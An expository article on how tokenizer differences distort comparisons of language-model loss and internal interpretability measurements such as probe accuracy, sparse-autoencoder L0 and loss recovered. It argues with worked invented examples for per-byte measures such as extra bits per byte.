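# Comparing internal measurements of language models that use different tokenizers

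## Tokenizers, bits per byte and the internal measurements people compare

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the finite list of tokens it can use. Developers choose a tokenizer before they train a model, and their choices differ. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

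Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside trained models, partly by measuring a model's internal state. They might report how accurately a simple classifier can read some fact from that state, or how much worse the model predicts text when a simplified copy replaces part of the state. Almost all of these measurements are averages over tokens. Two models with different tokenizers split the same text into different tokens, and different numbers of them, so the averages can differ even if the models are otherwise the same. The standard remedy when measuring how well a model predicts text is to calculate the score per byte instead of per token. It is much less clear whether this works for internal measurements.

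### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a method for compressing files. It repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes with a single byte that the file does not use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to translation models in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Those models typically worked with a list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had trouble with any word outside the list. The adapted version starts with single characters plus a mark for the end of a word, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one new symbol. Each merge adds one entry to the starting symbols, so the developer sets the vocabulary's size by deciding when to stop. Many current tokenizers start from the 256 possible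 bytes, so they can represent any text.

Sennrich and colleagues give a short program and a toy text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Including end marks, the text has 95 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 11. The letters "e" and "s" appear next to each other nine times, so the first merge creates "es" and shortens the text by nine symbols. The next two merges create "est" and then "est" with an end mark, and each removes nine more. The next two create "lo" and "low" and remove seven each. After ten merges, the vocabulary has grown to 21 entries and the text has shrunk to 28 symbols, with "newest" now a single token. To split a new word, the tokenizer replays the merges in the order it learned them. It splits "lowest", which is not in the toy text, into "low" and "est".

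A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text, because each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary and removes a token wherever the pair occurs. Later merges remove fewer tokens because the most common pairs are merged first. In the toy text, the tenth merge removes only three.

Real text behaves the same way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains language models from scratch on Polish written before 1918, varied the vocabulary size and held the rest of the tokenizer's training fixed. The average token covered 3.079 bytes of held-out text with a vocabulary of 4,000, 3.847 bytes with 16,000, and 4.208 bytes with 32,000. Making the vocabulary eight times larger therefore increased the text per token by about 37 percent. This measure is called bytes per token. It is the number of bytes in a text divided by the number of tokens the tokenizer splits it into, and nearly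 every correction for tokenizers uses it.

The number of bytes per token depends on the tokenizer's training text as well as its vocabulary size, because the merges are learned from that text. The 32,000-entry tokenizer from that sweep covers more old Polish per token than the 50,256-entry tokenizer of papuGaPT2, an earlier Polish model. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) presents a tokenizer for Indian languages with about 131,000 entries. On program code, it gets 3.39 bytes per token, while Gemma 3's tokenizer, with twice as many entries, gets 3.07. On English, Gemma 3's tokenizer gets more bytes per token. A bigger vocabulary also adds parameters, because the model stores one vector for each entry. Park and colleagues point out that these vectors can take up a noticeable part of a small model's parameters.

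The example below shows one sentence split by two invented tokenizers. Tokenizer A has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, and tokenizer B has a vocabulary of 131,072. A bar marks the end of each token, and a space belongs to the token that follows it.

```
A:  The| Ber|lin| Wall| fell| in| 19|89|.
B:  The| Berlin| Wall| fell| in| 1989|.
```

The sentence has 29 bytes. Tokenizer A splits it into nine tokens (3.2 bytes per token) and tokenizer B into seven (4.1 bytes per token). Each of these two lines shows a segmentation, which is a particular way of cutting a text into tokens. When processing the year, a model with tokenizer A has a step at which it has read "19" but not the decade, while a model with tokenizer B has no such step.

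### From cross-entropy to bits per byte

At each step a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at what comes next. The standard score looks only at the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. It takes the negative logarithm of that probability and averages over the text. For a text of T tokens:

cross-entropy = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

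Cross-entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token to which it gave a probability of 1/8 has a loss of three bits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy in nats. A perplexity of 11 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 11 equally likely tokens.

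Tokenizer A splits "1989" into "19" and "89", while tokenizer B keeps it as one token. If the model with tokenizer A gives "19" a probability of 1/4 and then gives "89" a probability of 1/8, its loss is 2 bits plus 3 bits, which is 5 bits for the year and 2.5 bits per token. If the model with tokenizer B gives "1989" the same overall probability, 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, its loss for the year is also 5 bits. But its average per token is twice as high, because those 5 bits fall on one token instead of two.

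The same problem appears in untrained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider one that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Its cross-entropy is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, whatever the text. That is 15 bits per token for tokenizer A and 17 for tokenizer B, so the model with the smaller vocabulary gets the lower (better) score even though neither has been trained. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, conclude that nobody should compare perplexity per token across vocabularies, since larger vocabularies tend to raise it.

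The way out is to stop averaging over tokens. The cost of the whole text, in bits, is a total, and one can share a total out over any units one likes. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) puts the derivation in one line:

total bits = tokens × (bits per token) = bytes × (bits per byte)

Dividing through by the number of bytes gives

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits per token)

The first factor is one over bytes per token. Bits per byte is therefore the cross-entropy in nats per token, divided by ln 2 (about 0.693) to convert it to bits, and divided again by bytes per token. For instance, the largest model in *Wieszcz-XIX* has a cross-entropy of 2.6726 nats per token on a held-out text of 189,138,427 bytes and 56,363,707 tokens. The text averages 3.356 bytes per token, so the model's cross-entropy is 1.149 bits per byte.

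Measuring per byte allows comparison across tokenizers because a text's size in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, while its token count does. As *Parameter Golf* (2026) explains, a model's predictions can drive a compression program, and bits per byte is the number of bits that program would need for each byte of the original text. *Parameter Golf* concerns a contest in building small models, where the organisers need such a unit to rank entries that use different tokenizers. One entrant may use a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, at about 2.4 bytes per token, and another may use 8,192, at about 3.7.

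In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) credit the researchers who built the Pile, a large collection of training text from 2020, with making bits per byte popular. The evaluation software that Biderman and colleagues maintain now reports it routinely. Magnusson and colleagues would prefer that everyone train with the same vocabulary, and they use bits per byte when that is impossible. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight works that recommend or use the metric for comparisons across tokenizers, but dispute the stronger claim in several of them that the tokenizer no longer matters under bits per byte.

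### Two invented models

The next example uses a longer text and pairs tokenizers A and B with one model each. The data in the table are invented, but the arithmetic is correct.

| | Model with tokenizer A | Model with tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Text, in bytes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Text, in tokens | 250,000 | 208,333 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Cross-entropy, nats per token | 2.40 | 2.88 |
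| Perplexity per token | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| Nats per byte | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bits per byte | 0.866 | 0.866 |

Both models have a total cross-entropy of about 600,000 nats on the same million bytes, so they predict this text equally well. The second model's cross-entropy per token is 20 percent higher only because its total is divided among fewer tokens. For the same reason, its perplexity per token is higher, by an even larger percentage.

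The figures of 4.0 and 4.8 bytes per token are plausible. A's vocabulary is the same size as Mistral Large 2's. On English text, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* reports 4.78 and 4.91 bytes per token for two tokenizers of about B's size, and 4.20 for one with 68,000 entries. These tokenizers come from different developers and were trained on different texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

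### What researchers measure inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, the model looks up a starting vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. A vector that the model computes at one token position in one layer is an activation. There is one residual-stream activation per token per layer, so on the invented text the first model produces 250,000 of them in each layer and the second produces 208,333.

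A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a city or what language a passage is in. If the probe does well on text it has not seen, the activations contain information about that property. The probe score is usually the probe's accuracy, and sometimes its cross-entropy. When the property belongs to single words, the score is an average over token positions. When it belongs to a whole passage, as sentiment does, researchers have to pick one token position to read or average the activations over several, so the choice of positions affects the probe's input, before any score is computed.

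Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a second, separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and these entries are its features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. For an activation x:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The first line computes one number for each feature and sets the negative ones to zero. The second multiplies each active feature's number by that feature's fixed direction and adds the results into a reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ while penalising the sum of the numbers in h, so that most of them end up at zero. Newer designs set numbers to zero more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest, and a JumpReLU autoencoder drops every number below a threshold learned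 for each feature. Researchers hope that each feature then responds to one recognisable thing, which they can check by reading the passages where it is most active.

One measurement of an autoencoder is L0, the average number of features active at a token position. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and note that earlier work found the most interpretable features at values between 20 and 200. In a TopK autoencoder, the designer sets L0 directly, because it equals k.

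A feature's activation frequency is the share of token positions at which it is active. The activation frequencies of all the features in the dictionary add up to L0. Researchers use activation frequency to find out what a feature is for. One test in *SAEBench* suppresses features that are much more frequent in biology texts than in Wikipedia articles, then checks whether the model loses dangerous biological knowledge and keeps the rest of its knowledge. Features that are never active are called dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens.

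The remaining measurements ask how much the reconstruction loses. Explained variance compares the autoencoder with the laziest possible substitute, which gives the average activation x̄ every time:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the baseline substitute scores 0. Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right, which gives the same information. Both averages in that fraction are over token positions.

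A reconstruction can be close to the original activation in distance and still lose information the model uses. So researchers also replace the real activation with the reconstruction at every position and measure the model's cross-entropy on the text, which is called the patched loss. They judge it by comparing it with the clean loss, from the untouched model, and the ablated loss, from the model with those activations replaced by zero or by their mean.

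loss recovered = (ablated loss − patched loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

With a clean loss of 3.0 nats per token, a patched loss of 3.2 and an ablated loss of 13.0, the autoencoder recovers 9.8 of the 10 nats, or 98 percent. High scores are easy to get on this scale because setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, the largest autoencoder trained by Gao and colleagues, with 16 million features, recovers 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 with that autoencoder inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

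Each of these measurements is an average over token positions or a ratio of such averages, so a stretch of text is weighted by the number of tokens it is split into. In the sentence about the Berlin Wall, the year accounts for two of the nine tokens under tokenizer A and one of the seven under tokenizer B.

Some studies already use models with different tokenizers. Karvonen and colleagues score autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama to study what determines the language a multilingual model answers in. It is easy to go from there to comparing one model's figures with another's. Suppose someone trains an autoencoder on each of the two invented models in the same way, runs both on the same million bytes, and finds a higher L0 for the second model. That model may represent more at any moment, or its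 tokens may just be longer, with more text in each one to represent. A difference in loss recovered or probe accuracy could likewise come from the models or from their tokenizers.

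## When dividing by bytes makes a comparison fair

Bits per byte rests on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each one given all the parts before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. If a tokenizer cuts a text into T tokens, then

log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all tokens before it)

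Each term on the right depends on where the tokenizer splits the text. The total is the log-probability of the whole text, which has the same meaning however the text is split, and the byte count does not depend on the splits either.

Other counts also work if they don't depend on the model's tokenizer. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) divides by the number of words. Taylor and McCoy divide every model's total by the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces from the text. They ran 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral 8x7B's tokenizer produces 13.8 percent more tokens from this text than Llama 3's does, and the correction raises that model's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99. The correction can also reverse the order of two models. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has a lower raw perplexity than Llama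 3.1 8B (6.26 against 6.40), but a higher one after the correction (6.68 against 6.40).

The chain rule assumes that the model predicts each token from everything before it, but real models have a limited context, which developers set in tokens. A context of 2,048 tokens holds about 8,200 bytes at tokenizer A's 4.0 bytes per token and about 9,800 at tokenizer B's 4.8. On long documents, the model with tokenizer B therefore predicts from more text, which lowers its bits per byte.

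### A test for other measurements

For any measurement that researchers average over tokens, the chain rule suggests checking whether the sum of its per-token values over a text means the same thing however a tokenizer splits the text. If it does, dividing the sum by the number of bytes in the text gives a fair average. Otherwise, dividing by bytes only rescales totals that can't be compared between models.

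In "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989.", the year and the space before it take up five bytes, which tokenizer A splits into two tokens and tokenizer B keeps as one. In the earlier example, each model's total loss on the year was 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Suppose each model's sparse autoencoder has a feature that is active on every token of a year. The feature is active on two tokens in the first model and one in the second, or 0.4 and 0.2 activations per byte. Its average per token is the same in both models, so here dividing by bytes creates a difference between them.

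The table applies the test to the measurements from the previous section.

| Measurement | Sum over the tokens of a text | First verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | Minus the log-probability of the text | Passes |
| Patched loss and ablated loss | Minus the log-probability of the text under the altered model | Pass, but the tokenizer determines how many activations the alteration changes |
| Loss recovered | A ratio of differences between such totals | Dividing by bytes changes nothing, and the baseline still depends on the tokenizer |
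| Explained variance | Total squared distance, above and below the line of a ratio | Fails: the token count cancels, but a word split into more tokens still weighs more |
| L0 | Number of feature activations in the text | Fails: one feature can count twice for one word |
| Activation frequency | Number of positions at which the feature is active | Fails in general, passes for a feature that is active once per event in the text |
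| Probe accuracy with a label on every token | Number of tokens classified correctly | Fails |
| Probe accuracy with one label per word or passage | Number of words or passages classified correctly | Passes, but the choice of positions still affects the probe's input |
| Probe cross-entropy with a label on every token | Total cost of the labels | Fails: a word split in two can pay twice for one label |

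Loss recovered needs no conversion because the factor that turns nats per token into nats per byte appears in every term and cancels. At 4.0 bytes per token, the earlier losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 13.0 nats per token become 0.75, 0.80 and 3.25 nats per byte, and the autoencoder still recovers 98 percent. This cancellation doesn't make the score comparable across models, since the ablated loss can differ with the tokenizer.

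Dividing by bytes does not make a probe's cross-entropy comparable across tokenizers, even though it resembles a language model's loss. A language model predicts each token after reading the earlier ones, so once it has read "Ber", "lin" is easy to predict and adds little to the loss. A probe predicts each label separately. If a tokenizer splits "Berlin" into two tokens and both carry the label "city", the full loss for that label is counted twice.

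### Untrained models do not tie

Passing the test makes the unit of measurement fair. It does not remove every effect of the tokenizer, even for loss. The untrained model from the previous section, which gives every token the same probability, shows this. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that its score per byte is

bits per byte = log₂(vocabulary size) / (bytes per token)

For the two invented tokenizers, this gives 15 / 4.0 = 3.75 bits per byte for A and 17 / 4.8 = 3.54 for B. Neither model has learned anything, but B scores better because its tokens are 20 percent longer and each takes only 13 percent more bits.

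To see how the score changes with vocabulary size on real text, Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a byte-pair tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of English web pages, up to a vocabulary of 1,048,576. They took every smaller vocabulary from the same list of merges and counted the tokens in held-out pages. The untrained score reaches its minimum, 3.24 bits per byte, at a vocabulary of 24,114 and rises to 3.93 at the largest one. For other kinds of text, the minimum is at a vocabulary of 504 for Hindi, 8,271 for program code and 117,360 for Russian. They found no minimum for Chinese within the range.

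On Schaeffer and Koyejo's English pages, a vocabulary of tokenizer A's size would score better before training than one of tokenizer B's size, the reverse of the invented example. Going from 15 to 17 bits per token improves the untrained score only if tokens become more than 13.3 percent longer. Their figures imply that tokens become only 13.2 percent longer over the whole range from 24,114 entries to 1,048,576. Vocabulary size alone therefore does not determine which untrained model scores better, and the method of building the vocabulary also matters. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding, can merge tokens across word boundaries. At a vocabulary of 200,000, its untrained score on English differs from that of ordinary byte-pair encoding by 0.88 bits per byte.

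The head start exists because the tokenizer has already learned something from text. It turns common strings into single tokens, so choosing tokens at random produces ordinary words far more often than choosing bytes at random. A tokenizer that simply cuts text into blocks of k bytes learns nothing from text and gives no head start. Its vocabulary has 256^k tokens, so the untrained loss is 8k bits per token, or 8 bits per byte, for every k.

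Bits per byte is still a valid measure of prediction, and both invented models score 0.866 bits per byte after training. But this final score doesn't measure how much training improved each model, because the second model had a head start. The first improved by 2.88 bits per byte and the second by 2.68.

### Bits per byte and task scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo also dispute that a lower score means a better model. Untrained models are the simplest counterexample. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, an untrained model that has to pick an option letter always picks the first, because no other letter takes fewer tokens. It gets 23 percent right with every vocabulary, but its bits per byte on the correct letters range from 4.34 to 10.00 across vocabularies.

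For trained models, Schaeffer and Koyejo used a collection that Clara Meister released in 2026. She had trained the same 24-layer network with each of 85 tokenizers, on the same documents in the same order. For each of four benchmarks, they measured every model's bits per byte on the benchmark's text and correlated it with the model's score. A correlation near −1 would mean that models that predict the text better reliably score higher. The correlations were +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar; −0.22 and −0.28 on the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval; and −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

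Scores on these benchmarks vary between training runs, and that noise weakens any correlation. Schaeffer and Koyejo estimate that it would cap the correlation at about 0.51 on MBPP and about 0.90 on BLiMP. All four correlations are less than half their caps, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models also differ in size as well as segmentation, ranging from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs more vectors.

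Part of the explanation is that bits per byte charges for things that a task score ignores. On a multiple-choice question, the cost of the correct answer splits into three terms:

bits for the correct answer = format + decision + rendering

The format term is the surprisal, in bits, of giving any of the offered options, the decision term is the surprisal of choosing the correct one among them, and the rendering term is the surprisal of its exact wording. Accuracy depends only on the choice among the options. Suppose a model gives the options a combined probability of 1/8, half of it on the correct one, and each option has only one wording. The correct answer then has a surprisal of 4 bits, 3 for format and 1 for the decision. If another tokenizer lowers the combined probability to 1/16 but doesn't change each option's share of it, the surprisal rises to 5 bits and accuracy stays the same.

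Schaeffer and Koyejo computed these terms for 49 trained models on four benchmarks. They scored each benchmark once by option letter and once by the text of the answer, which makes sixteen conditions across two sets of models. In all sixteen, the format term accounts for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision term does. The eight option-letter conditions are weak evidence, because every model performs at chance when it has to give a letter, so the decision term could vary little. The results on answer text are more informative, and they differ by benchmark. The total loss on the correct answer still has a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.81 on HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short passage, but only −0.37 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.

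Tomasz Limisiewicz, whose work on vocabulary size Schaeffer and Koyejo criticise, replied in a thread on X in October 2026. By their account, he argued that researchers should measure bits per byte on held-out text from the training mixture instead of on the benchmark's own text, and that this gives a useful though imperfect early sign of a model's performance. Their own figures partly support him, since bits per byte on the held-out mixture has a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores. They answer that the relation depends on the text, because models that predict multilingual text worse tend to score higher on BLiMP and MBPP. They add that bits per byte on GSM8K's own text has a correlation of only −0.22 with GSM8K scores across the same tokenizers. Both sides can be right, because bits per byte can help researchers forecast a benchmark score even if it doesn't measure the ability the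 benchmark tests.

The split into terms gives someone comparing autoencoders a reason to look beyond patched loss. Two reconstructions could each raise a model's loss by 0.05 bits per byte, one by making the model worse at choosing between answers and the other by making it less sure of the format.

### Why no metric has every desirable property

Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that one would want from a metric for comparing language models:

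- **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, a model gets the best expected score only if its probabilities match the true distribution of texts.
- **Same predictions, same score.** Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

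They prove that no metric has all three. Suppose two untrained models, one with tokenizer A and one with tokenizer B, give different probabilities to some texts. Suppose also that texts actually follow the first model's probabilities. In principle, there is always a third model that uses tokenizer A but gives every text the same probability as the second model does, because a lossless tokenizer can express any distribution over texts token by token.

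In this world the first model's predictions are the true probabilities, so it must score better than the third if only the true probabilities get the best score. The second and third models make the same predictions, so they must get the same score. The first model therefore scores better than the second, so the two untrained models do not tie.

The formal version adjusts the untrained models so that they only produce texts of one fixed length. It also allows the third model to be any set of conditional probabilities, however complicated. A network of limited size might not be able to make the copy, so the theorem would apply to such networks only with the added assumption that they can make it.

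No metric therefore has every desirable property. Bits per byte gives untrained models different scores when their tokenizers differ. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score makes those models tie, but models that predict equally well then get different scores, as with the 2.88 and 2.68 above. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that choosing a metric means choosing a question. Bits per byte measures how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, and the subtracted version measures how far the model's score has moved from its tokenizer's untrained score.

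The theorem applies to scores for predictions, and most internal measurements do not score predictions. The first property has no counterpart for L0, because there is no true L0 for a model to match. It does have one for a probe's cross-entropy, because the labels have a true distribution.

An internal measurement should be able to give different scores to two models that make identical predictions, because their internal activations can still differ. For example, one could add a few numbers to a trained model's residual stream that record the language of the passage, in a way that no later layer uses. Every prediction stays the same, but a probe for language may now do better, and an autoencoder has more to reconstruct. Ideally, the measurement would stay the same when only the segmentation changes. This is hard to check, because retraining a model with a new tokenizer also changes its internal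 activations.

The tie between untrained models does make sense for internal measurements, and the theorem does not rule it out for a measurement that lacks the other two properties. Researchers can check for a tie by running the same probe or training the same kind of autoencoder on untrained versions of both models. If the results already differ, training cannot have caused that difference. Researchers have to specify the untrained model more fully than they would for loss. Equal probabilities for all tokens determine the loss, but many sets of random weights produce nearly equal probabilities, and their activations differ. A tie before training doesn't guarantee that the tokenizer has no effect afterwards.

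### Normalizing by token frequency

A rival to bits per byte tries to correct for the vocabulary by asking how much better a model does than one that knows only how common each token is. Such a baseline is called a unigram model. It ignores the context and gives each token its overall frequency in the text. Roh, Oh and Lee proposed the correction for perplexity in 2020, and *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), a study of how large a vocabulary should be, turned it into a loss:

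unigram-normalized loss = −(1/T) × Σ log [ p(token | all tokens before it) / frequency of the token ]

Researchers usually normalize the loss because tokens from a larger vocabulary are rarer on average, and a model should not look worse because its tokens are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* describes the normalized loss as insensitive to vocabulary size, so that differences in it come from the language model's ability.

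Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this does not follow. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the loss is the model's cross-entropy per token minus the unigram model's. Converting both to bits per byte gives

unigram-normalized loss = (bytes per token) × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte)

The result is in bits per token. The tokenizer affects both the unigram baseline and bytes per token, the factor that bits per byte was supposed to remove.

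The two invented language models both have a loss of 0.866 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well. Suppose that the unigram model's loss is 10 bits per token with tokenizer A and 11 with tokenizer B, or 2.50 and 2.29 bits per byte. The normalized loss is then 4.0 × (0.866 − 2.50), or about −6.5 bits per token, for the first model and 4.8 × (0.866 − 2.29), or about −6.8, for the second. Lower values are better, so the second model appears to predict the text better than the first, even though it doesn't.

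*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* supports the loss by reporting that it rises and falls with bits per character, which on any one text is a constant multiple of bits per byte. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the reported correlation is 0.989. It covers models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. Larger models do better on both measures, which alone produces a strong correlation. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages, but hardly at all among children of the same age.

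Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published graph and grouped them by model size. Among models of the same size but with different vocabularies, the correlation between bits per character and normalized loss ranges from −0.61 to +0.48. After they subtracted each model size's average from both measures, the overall correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.057. The separate correlations are rough because each model size has only about nine points, but the best vocabulary size also depends on which measure is used. Bits per character is lowest at the largest vocabulary in the study, 96,256, for every model size. Normalized loss is lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

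The disagreement does not show that either measure is faulty. Improvement over a unigram model is reasonable to measure, but it still depends on the tokenizer. Anyone proposing a correction for an internal measurement should check it in the same way, within groups of models that differ only in their tokenizers, because a correlation across models of all sizes can look convincing even when the correction does nothing.

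### Other ways to cut the same text

The chain rule gives the probability of one sequence of tokens, but most texts can be split into tokens in many ways, because a tokenizer that has a token for "Berlin" usually also has tokens for its letters and some of its parts. If every string of letters within "Berlin" were in the vocabulary, there would be 32 ways to split the word. The tokenizer always produces the same split, but the model can give some probability to the others. The full probability of the text is the sum over all possible splits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that probability given to sequences the tokenizer never produces is lost, and that adding up all the sequences is not feasible.

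The usual calculation therefore slightly overestimates bits per byte. In the earlier example, the first model gave "19" and then "89" a combined probability of 1/32, or 5 bits. If all the other ways of splitting the year into tokens added another tenth of that probability, the correct figure would be 4.86 bits. The size of this error can differ between tokenizers, so it can bias a comparison towards one model.

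Schaeffer and Koyejo cite Cao and Rimell (2021) and Chirkova and colleagues (2023) for the finding that the tokenizer's own segmentation usually carries almost all of a text's probability. The exceptions are text unlike the training data and text with long, complex words. Other segmentations probably make little difference to a comparison on ordinary English prose, but a comparison on medical notes or an unfamiliar dialect might require estimating their probability.

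The probabilities of a text's different segmentations add up to the probability of the text, but activations can't be combined this way. Each segmentation gives the model a different series of activations, and adding them together would not produce activations for the text as a whole, so every internal measurement describes the model processing one segmentation.

### Bytes and meaning in different scripts

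Dividing by bytes no longer makes the comparison fair when the two models read texts in different languages, because writing systems use different numbers of bytes for the same content. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." takes 29 bytes. A Russian translation, "Берлинская стена пала в 1989 году.", takes 58, since each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. If an English model and a Russian model each need 29 bits to encode their version, the English model uses 1.0 bit per byte and the Russian one 0.5. The Russian model looks twice as good, although both models encoded the same content in the same number of bits.

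*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests how much this matters in practice. It uses 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model was trained on one language's part of a collection of translated texts, so the models had roughly the same content to learn from. On a separate set of translated sentences, the rank correlation between the number of bytes a language needs and its average bits per byte is −0.94, so ranking the languages by bits per byte is almost the same as ranking them by length in bytes. Chinese comes last because it needs so few characters that its translations are short even at three bytes per character.

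*Apples to Apples?* uses sentences that are translations of one another and compares each model's total loss per sentence, without dividing by length. Because the sentences share a meaning, the totals are directly comparable. The total has a rank correlation of 0.14 with the number of bytes, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten languages. The method works only with parallel text and assumes that the translations convey the same meaning. Within a single language, the paper still considers bits per byte suitable for comparing tokenizers.

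The same issue affects internal measurements on multilingual text, even when both models read the same documents. If a collection consists of English sentences and their Russian translations, and the Berlin sentence is typical, Russian supplies two-thirds of the bytes. Any average over bytes then gives Russian twice the weight of English for both models. If one model's probe is better on Russian and the other's is better on English by the same amount, the model that is better on Russian gets the better average only because UTF-8 uses more bytes for Russian. Reporting each language separately avoids this, and so does giving each sentence and its translation equal weight.

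## Comparing how well sparse autoencoders preserve a model

When two models have different tokenizers, the usual scores for how much of a model a sparse autoencoder preserves can rank their autoencoders differently. Suppose we train an autoencoder on the residual stream of each of the two invented models, called model A and model B after their tokenizers. The losses in the table are also invented.

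| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss, nats per token | 2.40 | 2.88 |
| Patched loss, nats per token | 2.80 | 3.36 |
| Ablated loss, nats per token | 7.40 | 7.68 |
| Loss recovered | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Rise from clean to patched loss, bits per byte | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Judged by loss recovered, model A's autoencoder is better. Judged by the rise in loss per byte, the two autoencoders are equally good.

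### The rise in loss per byte

A model with reconstructions inserted is still a language model. The reconstruction at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so the patched model gives a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the chain rule applies. Subtracting its log-probability for the text from the clean model's gives

total rise in loss = log p(text) under the clean model − log p(text) under the patched model

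Neither term depends on where the tokenizer splits the text, so the rise passes the test from the previous section. With losses in nats per token, the fair average is

extra bits per byte = (patched loss − clean loss) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

This is 0.40 / (0.693 × 4.0) for model A and 0.48 / (0.693 × 4.8) for model B, and both come to 0.144. With either model, a compression program would need about 18,000 more bytes to store the million-byte text if it used the patched version instead of the clean one.

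However, Model B's autoencoder reconstructs fewer activations for this text, and each reconstruction does more damage on average (0.48 nats against 0.40). This average might matter to someone who wants to know how well an autoencoder copies a single activation. Damage per byte is the better measure of how well the patched model still handles a text, because the text is the same for both models.

Extra bits per byte should appear next to the clean model's bits per byte, because a model that already predicts poorly has less predictive performance to lose. For example, an autoencoder that adds 0.144 bits per byte to a model at 0.866 raises the model's loss by 17 percent.

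Gao and colleagues measure the damage by finding how much training computation a model of the same family would need to reach the patched loss. This is how they arrived at the figure of a tenth for GPT-4. The method also works across tokenizers in one respect, which is that converting the losses to bytes would not change the answer, because the patched loss and the reference models' losses all use the same tokenizer. But the tokenizer may still affect how quickly loss falls as training computation grows. The method also requires a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes, which few researchers have.

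### Why loss recovered depends on the tokenizer

Loss recovered can be rewritten as

loss recovered = 1 − (patched loss − clean loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

The factor that converts the losses to bits per byte cancels here, but the two models get different scores because their denominators differ even in bits per byte. Ablation raises the loss by 1.80 bits per byte for model A and only 1.44 for model B, so the same rise of 0.144 is 8 percent of the denominator for model A and 10 percent for model B.

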